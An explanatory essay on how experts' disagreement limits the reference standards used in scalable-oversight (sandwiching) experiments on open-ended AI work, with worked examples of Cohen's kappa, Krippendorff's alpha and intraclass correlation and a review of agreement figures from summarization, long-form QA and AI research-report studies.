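# Expert disagreement as a limit on ground truth for open-ended AI work

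## Why tests of AI oversight need expert judgments as a reference

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are better at a task than the people in charge of them. In experiments on it, researchers give a non-expert an AI assistant, ask that person to judge a piece of work, and score the verdict against a reference, which may be an answer key or the verdict of experts. Scoring is easy with a multiple-choice exam but harder with open-ended work, which has no fixed list of answers, such as a report, a summary, a story or a change to a program. Someone has to judge how good such work is, and competent people may disagree.

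*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of research reports written by AI systems, describes two long reports on Japan's elderly consumer market from 2020 to 2050. One estimates total demand under three scenarios, suggests that demand in 2050 could stay stable if higher spending per person offsets a smaller elderly population, and examines how much the forecast depends on its assumptions. The other divides the elderly into several markets, such as older adults living alone, who may need home care and deliveries, and active retirees, who may spend on travel and leisure.

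Suppose a person who knows nothing about Japanese demography has to decide which report is better and can question an AI assistant. She picks the first. Suppose two specialists in consumer markets then check her verdict. One agrees with her, because the task was to assess a market over thirty years and the first report estimates its size. The other prefers the second report, because a total that changes so much with its assumptions is of little use to a business deciding what to sell. Neither is unreasonable, and Wu and colleagues themselves observe that both reports address the task and inform different parts of it. The researchers still have to mark the non-expert's verdict right or wrong, but they have no agreed expert judgment to compare it with.

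### How a sandwiching experiment runs

The experimental design behind this case is called sandwiching because the model's ability at the chosen task lies between that of typical people and that of experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed it into a research programme and tried out a simplified version. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea further back, to 2019 work by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell.

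Researchers want to know whether people could supervise a system that outperforms every expert, but nobody could tell whether supervision of such a system had worked. Sandwiching recreates this problem on a smaller scale. Non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do and that they cannot simply trust, while experts who take no part in the supervision can spot the mistakes.

An experiment begins with choosing a task that the model does badly when simply asked, even though it has most of the skill or knowledge the task needs. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as further training on a moderate number of good examples, would make it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable but still performs poorly when simply asked. Without this gap between capability and performance, the experiment would measure what the model knows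 and provide little evidence about whether people can get that knowledge out of it.

The non-experts then try to get the model to do the task well. They understand the task and want to do it properly, but they lack some skill or knowledge they need to do it reliably or to supervise the model's attempts. They may prompt the model, retrain it, have copies of it argue with one another, or use any other oversight technique. They may not use any help from the experts, including anything experts have already written. In Cotra's illustration, as Bowman and colleagues retell it, people with no clinical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without talking to a clinician or consulting the medical literature. They might ask the model the same question in many ways and accept only the answers that stay consistent. That could fail because a model can be consistently wrong, and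 the non-experts have no straightforward way to find out.

The non-experts continue until they are convinced that the model does the task well. The experts become involved only at this point, when they review the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. If the non-experts fell short, the researchers revise the technique and repeat the cycle. The aim is a technique that works on the first attempt without expert correction, because no such correction will be available once systems surpass the experts.

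Bowman and colleagues require their experts to have all the skills or knowledge needed to oversee the task and to make an honest effort to do so. They treat the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision that anyone can give the model. They describe the experts as a single party and do not require any two of them to reach the same verdict.

The first experiments did not need to collect expert judgments as a reference, because they used multiple-choice questions with an answer key. Bowman and colleagues described this as a relaxation of the full design and listed the use of unambiguous questions among the limits of their findings.

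### When there is no answer key

A task can involve long answers without being open-ended. In one of their two studies, Recchia and colleagues had participants check long answers written by a version of GPT-4 with the help of online research, but those answers could still be correct or incorrect. Ground truth becomes difficult to establish when a question has no answer key.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. On crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, success is verifiable and experts reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and "reasonable experts may disagree" about them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they would struggle to write down the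 rule they apply. Others are hard to supervise, meaning that human judgment about them is systematically flawed.

To test oversight methods, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that are easy for a specialist to supervise and hard for anyone else. On such tasks, they write, "expert evaluation provides a ground truth", and researchers can measure how much a method helps non-experts. The proposal is coherent, since specialists can judge some fuzzy tasks well. But it depends on finding those tasks, which requires checking that specialists do judge them well, and that is hard without an answer key. Bowkis and colleagues count writing among the fuzzy tasks on which people can give a reliable signal, which is a testable claim about human judges. To get around the lack of an answer key, they also suggest using research questions that scientists have already settled but whose answers appeared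 too late for the model to have learned them.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied sandwiching to an open-ended product. Non-experts had to get a model to write the requirements document for a website, which sets out what the site must do. In the stated design, experts had their usual role of staying out of the writing and assessing the result at the end. In practice, the researchers scored the result against a target document. They started from real websites, had language models write a requirements document for each, and treated that document as what the user wanted. They then split it into separate requirements and scored the new document by the share it satisfied, so meeting 12 out of 20 would score 0.6. In the large-scale runs, an AI judge did the scoring and another model played the user.

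This makes judging an open-ended product close to grading a test with an answer key, which is sensible where a target exists. It would not help with the two reports on Japan, because nobody has a hidden ideal report to compare them with. Anyone writing a checklist in advance would have to decide how much weight to give a forecast relative to an account of consumer groups, and the specialists disagree about exactly that. Without a target, the experts' verdict has to serve as the reference. The usual measure of success, the gap recovered, also depends on that verdict, since it is the assisted judge's gain over an unaided judge divided by the expert's lead over the unaided judge.

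### Ground truth and reference standard

Ground truth is the correct verdict on a piece of work, if there is one. A reference standard is the judgment that researchers score other judgments against, whether or not it is correct. People often say "ground truth" when they mean a reference standard.

Medicine has established terms for this difference. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, defines a clinical reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has a condition. A gold standard would be a reference standard free of error. The method being tested is called the index test. In the Japan case, the assisted non-expert is the index test and the specialists are the reference standard, but nobody knows whether they are a gold standard.

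Researchers in medical AI have used the term "ground truth" more loosely. *The problem with the ‘truth’*, a paper on diagnosing endometriosis, explains it as the reference standard that developers use to label their training data. For example, the labels might come from an expert radiologist's reading of a set of scans, and a model trained on them may learn to repeat that radiologist's opinion. The usage is changing. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, the 2024 update of CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, replaced "ground truth" with "reference standard".

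The two can differ widely even in a carefully documented study. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software for detecting inflammation around the roots of teeth, points out that researchers can satisfy every guideline by reporting who labelled the images, how qualified they were and how much they varied, even if the labels come from reading the same images that the software analyses. The review mentions a label with a sensitivity of 0.27 against histopathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope. Such a label catches about 27 of every 100 cases that histopathology confirms.

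*TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, explains that errors of this kind can distort a score in either direction. A model may look inaccurate because the reference missed real disease, or look accurate because it reproduces the bias of the clinicians who made the labels. The same could happen to an assisted judge of research reports. If the reference comes from a single expert who overrates forecasts, a non-expert who also overrates them will score well, and one who notices that a forecast has no support will lose marks.

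Dentists can check a diagnosis by sending tissue to a laboratory, but judges of a research report have only partial checks. They can follow its citations, redo its arithmetic, or wait to see whether its forecasts come true, but none of this shows which of two sound reports is better. So when experts disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or the work may have no single correct verdict because its value depends on what the reader needs. Experts can also agree and be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves.

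*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of methods for grading customer-service AI agents, states that "disagreement statistics among evaluators cannot say which verdict is correct." The study therefore used human judgments as its reference. Annotators gave separate verdicts on whether an agent handled a request correctly and whether it obeyed company policy, without seeing the automated evaluators' verdicts. When a disagreement was adjudicated, through discussion or a further ruling, the researchers kept the original labels and recorded a written justification for the new one. These steps keep the reference independent of the systems it will grade, but they cannot guarantee that it is right. *DECODE* (2026), a study of automated attempts to explain what goes on inside AI models, acknowledges this limit, describing its reference set as the author's interpretation "rather than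 independent ground truth".

### Experts, trained raters and lay readers

Who supplies the reference also matters. An expert here is someone who knew the subject well enough before the experiment to judge the work without help. A trained rater has learned a scoring procedure, usually from written guidelines and practice cases, and may know little about the subject. A lay reader has neither expert knowledge nor training in scoring. The guide *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) allows researchers, domain experts or general annotators to serve as raters, and recommends using several raters when the quality being judged is subjective. *Deep learning workflow in radiology* distinguishes strong labellers, who are experts, from weak ones, who include novices.

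Two trained raters may agree because the same guidelines taught them to reward the same things. Agreement between two experts who have never met and were given no guidelines is better evidence that they are responding to a real feature of the work, although shared schooling can mislead them too. Lay readers are well placed to judge whether a text is clear to lay readers, but not whether its demography is sound.

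Job titles and degrees are a rough guide to expertise. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) recruited paid participants through an online platform to compare pairs of AI-written research reports, with five participants judging each pair. Participants needed a graduate degree or doctorate, plus either verified expertise in computer science or an advanced specialisation in AI or a neighbouring field. These requirements are substantial, but they still admit people who have never worked on the topic of the reports they compare. GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, instead draws its graders from the occupations concerned. Expertise also depends on the task. Bowman and colleagues excluded two of their ten participants from the analysis because they did too well without the model to count as non-experts; one seemed to be unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

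### Three questions about expert verdicts

Many studies collect only one verdict on each item, so their data can't show how far experts agree when they judge the same open-ended work separately. Wu and colleagues, for example, compare their automated evaluator with "human preferences" that come from a single reviewer on the project team, who read 80 pairs of reports and chose the first, the second or a tie. The reviewer may well have been right throughout, but without a second opinion, nobody can tell how many of the 80 choices another qualified reader would have made differently.

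When experts disagree about a case, researchers might take a majority vote, ask the experts to discuss the case until they agree, or let a more senior colleague decide. Each procedure yields the single verdict that scoring needs, but that verdict may not be correct more often than a single expert's. Even a large majority of experts can be wrong, as physicists were in the nineteenth century when most of them believed that light travelled through an aether.

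Low agreement between experts can prevent an experiment from showing whether a method of assistance works. Suppose two experts each choose the better report in 100 pairs, with no ties allowed, and differ on 30. An assisted non-expert who judges the same pairs will agree with exactly one of the experts on each of those 30. Her score can therefore differ by as much as 30 points depending on whose verdicts the researchers use, and a method that looks successful when judged against one expert might look useless against the other.

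## How agreement between experts is measured

The simplest measure of agreement between two experts is raw agreement, the share of cases in which they make the same choice. If they compare 100 pairs of reports and choose the same report in 70 of them, their raw agreement is 70%. This figure is easy to misread because two people choosing between two reports will often agree by chance.

### Correcting for chance

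How often two experts would agree by chance depends on how often each picks each option. Suppose two editors read 100 pairs of reports, pick the better report in every pair, and agree on 68. If each picks the left-hand report half the time, they would agree on about 50 pairs by chance, so 68 would be somewhat better than chance. But if each picks the left-hand report 80% of the time, they would agree on about 68 pairs even if their choices were unrelated, because both would pick the left in 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and the right in 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

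Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, builds this correction into a formula:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge reaches each verdict. Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

| | Each editor picks the left report 50% of the time | Each editor picks the left report 80% of the time |
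|---|---|---|
| Both pick left | 34 | 64 |
| Both pick right | 34 | 4 |
| They differ | 32 | 32 |
| Raw agreement | 68% | 68% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0 |

The editors differ on 32 pairs in both cases, but one editor's choice is a better predictor of the other's in the first case. When neither side is a favourite, one editor picks the right-hand report in 50 pairs, and the other also picks it in 34 of them. That is 68%, compared with her overall rate of 50%. When both favour the left, one editor picks the right-hand report in 20 pairs, and the other also picks it in 4 of them. That is 20%, the same as her overall rate.

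A raw agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also publish how often the judges gave each verdict. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* describes a panel that reviewed whether a group of caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of panel members agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of the cases. If each member called 80% of the operations appropriate, chance alone would produce 68% agreement, and the pairs at the lower end would have agreed less often than that.

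### When one verdict dominates

Kappa can be low even when judges usually agree. Suppose two editors check ten reports for serious errors, and each flags a different report. They agree on the other eight, but editors who each flag one report in ten would agree 82% of the time by chance, so kappa is −0.11. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, reports the same kappa for ratings of the form of the software's summaries. The ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but almost all of them fell in a single category, so chance agreement was high.

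Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault in kappa. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (2023) recounts Kilem Gwet's objection that the estimate of chance agreement uses all the ratings, as if the judges had made every one of them at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the group is very homogeneous. Their reply is persuasive for the ten reports, because a set with hardly any errors gives little chance to see whether two editors can recognise one.

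Gwet's alternative coefficient, AC1, usually stays higher when one verdict dominates because it assumes a different level of chance agreement. In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out that this level cannot be observed directly and follows from a model of how the judges would behave if they were not responding to the same thing. For a two-way choice, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of left-hand picks. For the editors who both favour the left, this is 32%, which gives an AC1 of 0.53. Another convention fixes chance agreement at 50% and gives 0.36. The same 100 pairs can therefore yield 0, 0.36 or 0.53. The value of 0.53 is hard to accept because these editors' choices are unrelated, and Menzner and Leidner warn that AC1 can be positive in this situation.

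They advise researchers to choose a coefficient before seeing the results and to report it with the raw agreement and the frequency of each verdict. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) includes raw agreement for a similar reason. On some of its questions nearly every answer is "no", so a low kappa could result from the lopsided answers rather than inconsistent judging.

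### How far the scores of AI judges fall

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest measurement of how correcting for chance changes agreement scores in practice. It scored 21 AI judges against existing labels on three benchmarks, using about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers with verdicts from human experts, raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85% and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51, with each judge's score falling by 34 to 41 points. The average fall was about 24 points on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify correct answers, and about 10 on RewardBench, where each item pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one.

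Chance agreement cannot explain the whole gap on MT-Bench between raw agreement of 85% and the kappa of about 0.48 that Norman and colleagues found. They put chance agreement at about a third, because the benchmark allows three verdicts (the first answer, the second or a tie). At that level, kappa would be 0.78, and chance agreement would have to be about 71% to bring it down to 0.48. Ties are a more likely explanation for much of the gap. The raw scores leave out every pair that the human experts called a tie, while the kappa values apparently include them, so a judge that seldom declares a tie would score lower only on kappa.

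RewardBench gives a cleaner comparison because it has two verdicts and Norman and colleagues randomised which answer came first. Chance agreement is then close to 50%, so kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one. A judge that is right 94% of the time has a kappa of 0.88. Both numbers describe the same performance, and either measure would rank judges in the same order. Correcting for chance matters more when one verdict dominates or when researchers compare tasks with different numbers of possible verdicts.

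Randomising the answer order was necessary because the benchmark's standard set-up always places the preferred answer first. In that set-up, a judge that picks the first answer on 95% of items has raw agreement and chance agreement of 95% each, so its kappa is 0. Every judge would have scored 0, however good it was. With the order randomised, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

### Ordered scores and larger panels

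Plain kappa is poorly suited to scores on a scale because it treats scores of 1 and 2 as the same level of disagreement as scores of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for scores that are close. The penalty is proportional to the distance between the two scores with linear weights, and to the square of that distance with quadratic weights.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of judges and also works when some judges have skipped some items:

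α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between scores that different judges gave to the same work. D_e is the average disagreement between scores drawn at random from the whole pool. Researchers choose how to measure the disagreement between two scores. If they use the squared difference, and it averages 0.5 for two scores of the same report and 2 for two scores from the pool, alpha is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75.

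For two judges and unordered categories, alpha is very close to Cohen's kappa, and some guides treat them as identical. They differ slightly because kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each judge uses each category, while alpha pools the two judges' ratings. One of Norman and colleagues' judges, Qwen 3 8B, had a kappa of 0.289 and an alpha of 0.257 on the same items.

The intraclass correlation is designed for numerical scores and gives reliability as a share of variance:

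reliability = variance between works / (variance between works + variance between judges + remaining variance)

Suppose editors score reports out of ten. Differences between the reports contribute a variance of 1, differences in the editors' generosity contribute 0.25, and everything else contributes 0.75. The reliability of one editor's score is the reports' share of the total variance, which is 1 / 2, or 0.5. This version of reliability measures absolute agreement. If the researchers only need to know which reports are better, they can leave out the generosity term, because a lenient editor is lenient to every report. The resulting reliability, 0.57, measures consistency. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a clear gap between them shows that some judges score systematically higher than others.

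An ordinary correlation does not show whether one expert consistently scores lower than another. If one editor always scores reports exactly one point below another, their scores correlate perfectly but never match.

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research, makes the choice depend mainly on the type of judgment, the number of judges and whether any ratings are missing. Applied to expert verdicts on open-ended work, the guidance comes to roughly this:

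| Type of verdict | Judges | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way choice or other categories | Two | Cohen's kappa | Unstable when one verdict dominates |
| Two-way choice or other categories | Three or more, with equal numbers per work | Fleiss's kappa, a version for larger groups | Also sensitive to a dominant verdict |
| Ordered scores | Two | Weighted kappa | Depends on the weights |
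| Categories or scores, with or without gaps | Two or more | Krippendorff's alpha | Depends on how researchers measure distance |
| Numerical scores | Two or more | Intraclass correlation | Has several versions that give different values |

The intraclass correlation can measure the reliability of a single judge's ratings or of a panel's average. The panel's figure is usually higher, by an amount that the Spearman-Brown formula predicts, so a reliability of 0.8 for the average of five editors does not mean that any one of them is that reliable.

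James also asks researchers to publish confidence intervals, which are much needed in small expert studies. With 68 agreements in 100 pairs and neither side favoured, the 95% confidence interval for the editors' kappa of 0.36 is about 0.18 to 0.54.

### How the choice of works changes agreement

A kappa of 0.36 depends on the 100 pairs of reports as well as on the two editors who compared them. Suppose that in 36 of the pairs one report is plainly bad and both editors reject it. In the other 64, the reports are so close in quality that each editor in effect chooses at random, and they agree on 32. They then agree on 68 pairs in total, which gives a kappa of 0.36 if 50 agreements are expected by chance.

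If the researchers replace 32 of the close pairs with pairs that contain a plainly bad report, the same editors, reading just as carefully, will agree on about 84 pairs, and their kappa will rise to 0.68. If the researchers instead remove all the bad reports, agreement will fall to about 50% and kappa to about 0.

Similarly, the reliability of scores falls when the items being scored are closer in quality. If differences between the reports in the earlier example contributed a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, the editors' reliability would fall from 0.5 to 0.2 with no change in their leniency or their errors. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* found this pattern in synthetic data for tests of human behaviour, where the intraclass correlation rose strongly with the variance between subjects.

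Researchers can raise expert agreement by adding bad work to the set being judged, but they will learn little more about whether experts can judge the good work. This is awkward for experiments on oversight, because the most interesting comparisons are often between two competent pieces of work.

A single figure for a mixed set of items can also hide how much agreement varies within it. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed human ratings of how well short summaries describe pieces of code. Alpha was 0.75 overall, 0.54 on summaries where only two of the three raters gave the same score, and about 0 where all three gave different scores. Part of this pattern results from sorting the summaries by how much the raters disagreed. Still, it shows that a respectable overall figure doesn't guarantee agreement on the contested cases.

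For these reasons, verbal labels do not carry over well from one task to another. On a widely used scale from 1977, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". The two editors' agreement went from fair to substantial when the researchers swapped 32 pairs. Conventions also vary by measure. James notes that medical researchers often require an intraclass correlation above 0.75 before they call reliability strong. *The reliability of repeated TMS measures in older adults and in patients*, a study of magnetic brain stimulation, cites 0.70 as acceptable but acknowledges that the threshold is arbitrary.

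How abstentions are counted can change which of two agreement levels is higher. *JudgeProfile* (2026) had 19 AI judges compare pairs of responses, both overall and on particular attributes. When two judges both picked a side, they agreed more often on the attributes than on overall preference. When abstentions counted as a third verdict, the order reversed, with an average kappa of 0.49 for overall preference and about 0.43 for the attributes. Kappas are therefore best compared when they come from the same works, the same set of verdicts and the same formula.

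### Agreement with one's own earlier verdict

An expert may also disagree with herself. If an editor judges the same pairs again after a few weeks, the share of verdicts she repeats measures her consistency. Researchers rarely measure this. *Consistency is Key* (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that did.

The same study asked 16 online workers to label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart, on four tasks such as recognising offensive language. The workers repeated their own labels 74% of the time and matched one another's 67% of the time. If two workers had the same leanings and wavered independently, they would presumably also match about 74% of the time. On that assumption, wavering alone would produce about 26 of the 33 percentage points of disagreement between workers. The workers were not experts, and the researchers had chosen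 texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so the proportions may be quite different for editors comparing reports. The calculation is still worth doing for experts, because lasting differences of opinion can't be separated from wavering without a second round of labels.

AI judges can also be inconsistent. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that their scores for the same text often changed from one run to the next. Norman and colleagues found much more stable scores, but they had turned off the random variation in the models' output.

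### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures the right thing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which makes it perfectly reliable but always wrong.

As a judge, Qwen 3 8B was consistent across repeated runs but biased by the order of the answers. Its agreement with itself on MT-Bench was 0.992, the highest of any judge Norman and colleagues tested for consistency. But it favoured answers in one position, which won about 69% of the time when each pair appeared in both orders. On JudgeBench, it changed its verdict on 37% of items when the answers were swapped.

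High agreement between judges does not rule out a bias they share. Two editors who always prefer the longer report will have a kappa of 1, provided the longer report is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Adding more editors with the same taste would not correct the bias, because averaging removes random errors but leaves shared ones. Swapping the order of two reports exposes a position bias because order has nothing to do with quality. A shared preference for reports with forecasts is much harder to test this way, since a forecast may be part of what makes a report good.

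## How far experts agree on summaries and long answers

Summaries are among the easiest kinds of open-ended work to test, because they are short and a judge can check them against the source. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired freelancers to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and used their choices to train a language model. The researchers also judged some pairs themselves. On summaries from one of their models, they agreed with one another 73% of the time, and the freelancers agreed with them 77% of the time. Both figures exclude pairs on which a judge had no preference.

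Assuming the judges favoured neither position, kappa was 0.46 among the researchers and 0.54 between freelancers and researchers. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the standard errors of the two agreement percentages are 4 and 2 points.

The freelancers did so well partly because the researchers had trained them. The researchers told them which summary they had chosen in some of the pairs and why, kept only freelancers who agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest performers. They did this because an earlier project had produced summaries that its freelancers rated highly and its researchers did not. The 77% therefore measures how well people can learn the researchers' standard, while the 73% measures how far the researchers shared it. Stiennon and colleagues had defined their goal as summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments",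 and those judgments conflicted on about one pair in four.

Agreement also depended on which summaries were being compared. The researchers agreed about 65% of the time (kappa about 0.30) when both summaries came from the same fully trained model, and about 80% of the time (kappa about 0.60) when one came from a simpler model and the other from the post's author. They agreed on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed, but those judgments were no longer independent. The freelancers agreed with one another 72% of the time in the training data, and using the majority vote of three freelancers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

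*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a later OpenAI project, applied the same approach to whole books. Two trained raters read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and scored the models' summaries from 1 to 7. The two raters agreed on which of the models' summaries was better nearly 80% of the time, which would be a kappa of just under 0.6 if ties did not affect the figure.

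Two features of the design probably helped raters agree. The summaries came from models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, so some pairs must have been far apart in quality. The instructions also told raters to judge how good each summary was for its length. In the Reddit project, judges had to decide for themselves how much extra coverage justified a longer summary, a choice that Stiennon and colleagues call arbitrary.

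### Experts and crowd workers

In *SummEval* (2020), three experts who had each already written a research paper or thesis on summarization scored summaries that 16 models had produced from 100 news articles. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 on each of four qualities, which were coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency. Relevance means that the summary picks out the important content, and consistency means that the article supports everything in the summary.

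In SummEval, Krippendorff's alpha for the experts' scores was 0.41 in the first round. The experts then reviewed the scores that differed by more than two points, this time seeing one another's scores, and alpha rose to 0.71. The second round corrected obvious mistakes, but it also gave each expert a reason to move towards the others, as the researchers acknowledge. The first-round figure is therefore the better measure of how far the experts agreed independently.

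Five crowd workers scored the same summaries and reached an alpha of 0.49, higher than the experts' first result, but their average scores had a correlation close to 0 with the experts'. The crowd workers disagreed in much the same pattern on all four qualities, and the researchers suspect that they based every score on one overall impression of the summary. A project that used only crowd workers would have had reference scores that looked slightly more reliable than the experts' first round but measured something else.

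### Summaries by current models

SummEval's systems date from 2020 or earlier, and studies of newer models report both much higher and much lower agreement. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) tests a method in which a language model evaluates its own summary and rewrites it. Raters compared the first draft with the rewritten one, and their alpha was 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.83). But before the main test, the researchers had already made sure that the raters largely agreed, with a kappa above 0.70 on practice cases.

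Written guidance appears to have a similar effect. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), raters scored summaries that combined customers' reviews with product information. Their agreement (alpha) rose from 0.70 in the first round to 0.86 in the second. The researchers credit the improvement on relevance to more comprehensive guidelines, which standardised what counted as important.

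The low figures come from finance. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts rated language models' analyses of financial reports on five qualities. Alpha was close to 0 throughout and sometimes negative. The researchers conclude, plausibly, that the experts applied different personal standards, but their method would have produced low values anyway because they calculated alpha separately for each model. A single model's analyses are likely to be similar in quality, which lowers alpha.

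These results don't show whether experts agree more or less about summaries now that models write better ones. The high figures mostly reflect how well training and guidelines can get a group of raters to agree. The 0.41 from SummEval's first round is still the most informative figure for experts who score summaries separately and use their own judgment, although the summaries came from systems that are more than six years old.

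### Long answers and two opposite verdicts

People judging a long answer usually have no source text that settles what it should contain, so they have to rely on their knowledge of the field. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in seven fields, each with at least a bachelor's degree and work experience in their field. The experts compared 140 pairs of answers to questions from two Reddit forums. Some pairs had two human answers, and the others had one human answer and one by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Each comparison took 15 to 30 minutes and ended with a written justification.

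Fleiss's kappa was 0.65 in history, 0.52 in biology, 0.50 in physics and 0.40 in economics, the four fields with more than one expert. Each figure is based on only 20 pairs. For the two physicists, a kappa of 0.50 means they agreed on about 15 of the 20 pairs, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. The order of the fields could therefore be due to chance.

One question on which the physicists disagreed was how a loudspeaker can vibrate at several frequencies at once. Answer A began with the claim that it doesn't. Answer B used the analogy of a steady ocean wave with a second, shorter wave pushed into it. The two combine into a new pattern, much as sound waves do.

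The first expert chose A because it was more accurate. This expert objected that ocean waves are transverse (the water moves at right angles to the direction of travel), while sound waves are longitudinal (the air moves back and forth along the direction of travel). The second expert chose B because the image of the ocean made the explanation easier to follow.

Both experts had a point. The objection is roughly right about the physics, but the analogy was meant to explain how waves add together, which both kinds do in the same way. Clarity also matters a great deal on a forum called Explain Like I'm Five. The experts could have agreed on every fact about waves and still disagreed about how much a flawed analogy should count against an answer that a beginner can understand.

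Experts can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. When two biologists compared two answers about how sperm come to carry an X or a Y chromosome, both preferred the same one. One thought the answers contained nearly the same information but the preferred one had a clearer example. The other thought the losing answer lacked detail and didn't distinguish between men and women. An agreement statistic counts this as a match, even though the biologists disagreed about how much was wrong with the losing answer.

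Larger studies of long answers have often collected only one judgment per answer. For *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), 484 experts in 32 fields wrote questions from their own work and then judged language models' answers to them. They assessed how useful each answer was and whether each claim in it was true, relevant and supported by its source. Because the experts judged answers only to their own questions, no answer received an independent second opinion.

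Malaviya and colleagues checked the labels on 60 questions in engineering and 60 in medicine, fields in which they had expertise, and agreed with more than 85% of most kinds of label. But they were reviewing existing labels, which tests whether those labels were defensible. A second expert labeling the same questions from scratch might have matched fewer of them.

For *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025) collected 168 reviews from 17 specialists in life cycle assessment, the study of a product's environmental impact from raw material to disposal. Only a few answers received more than one review, so the researchers could not calculate agreement between reviewers. They used the standard error of each model's average score instead. This is a poor substitute because it mixes differences between answers with disagreement between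 reviewers, and it shrinks as reviews accumulate even if the reviewers never agree.

### Research reports written by AI agents

AI agents can now search for sources and write long reports on request, and some studies evaluating these reports are much larger. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three experts from a pool of 16 judge each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.43, with a narrow confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.44.

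All three experts chose the same report in 57.8% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected by chance. In the other 42%, they split two to one. The researchers recorded the majority's choice as correct, so the recorded answer in those pairs would have reversed if one expert in the majority had chosen the other report.

Lv and colleagues deliberately made the comparisons difficult. Before the experts saw any reports, human reviewers and an AI checker removed those with obvious factual errors, disorganised citations or shallow reasoning, and kept the two best for each question. The experts also rotated across subjects, including law, business, science and health. All had at least a master's degree and could read a long report critically, but many of their verdicts were probably on subjects outside their own field.

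Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, report only 55% agreement between experts who ranked reports on computer science questions. Four of the five experts were computer scientists. For each of 200 questions, two experts independently ranked three reports, which produced 600 pairs. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes.

Much of the difference from Lv and colleagues' result comes from ties. The experts awarded gold, silver and bronze medals and could give two reports the same medal. If one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner, the 55% agreement rate counts that as a disagreement. Calculating kappa exactly would require the share of ties. But if the two experts gave each of the three possible verdicts at similar rates to each other, chance agreement was at least a third, and kappa was at most about 0.33.

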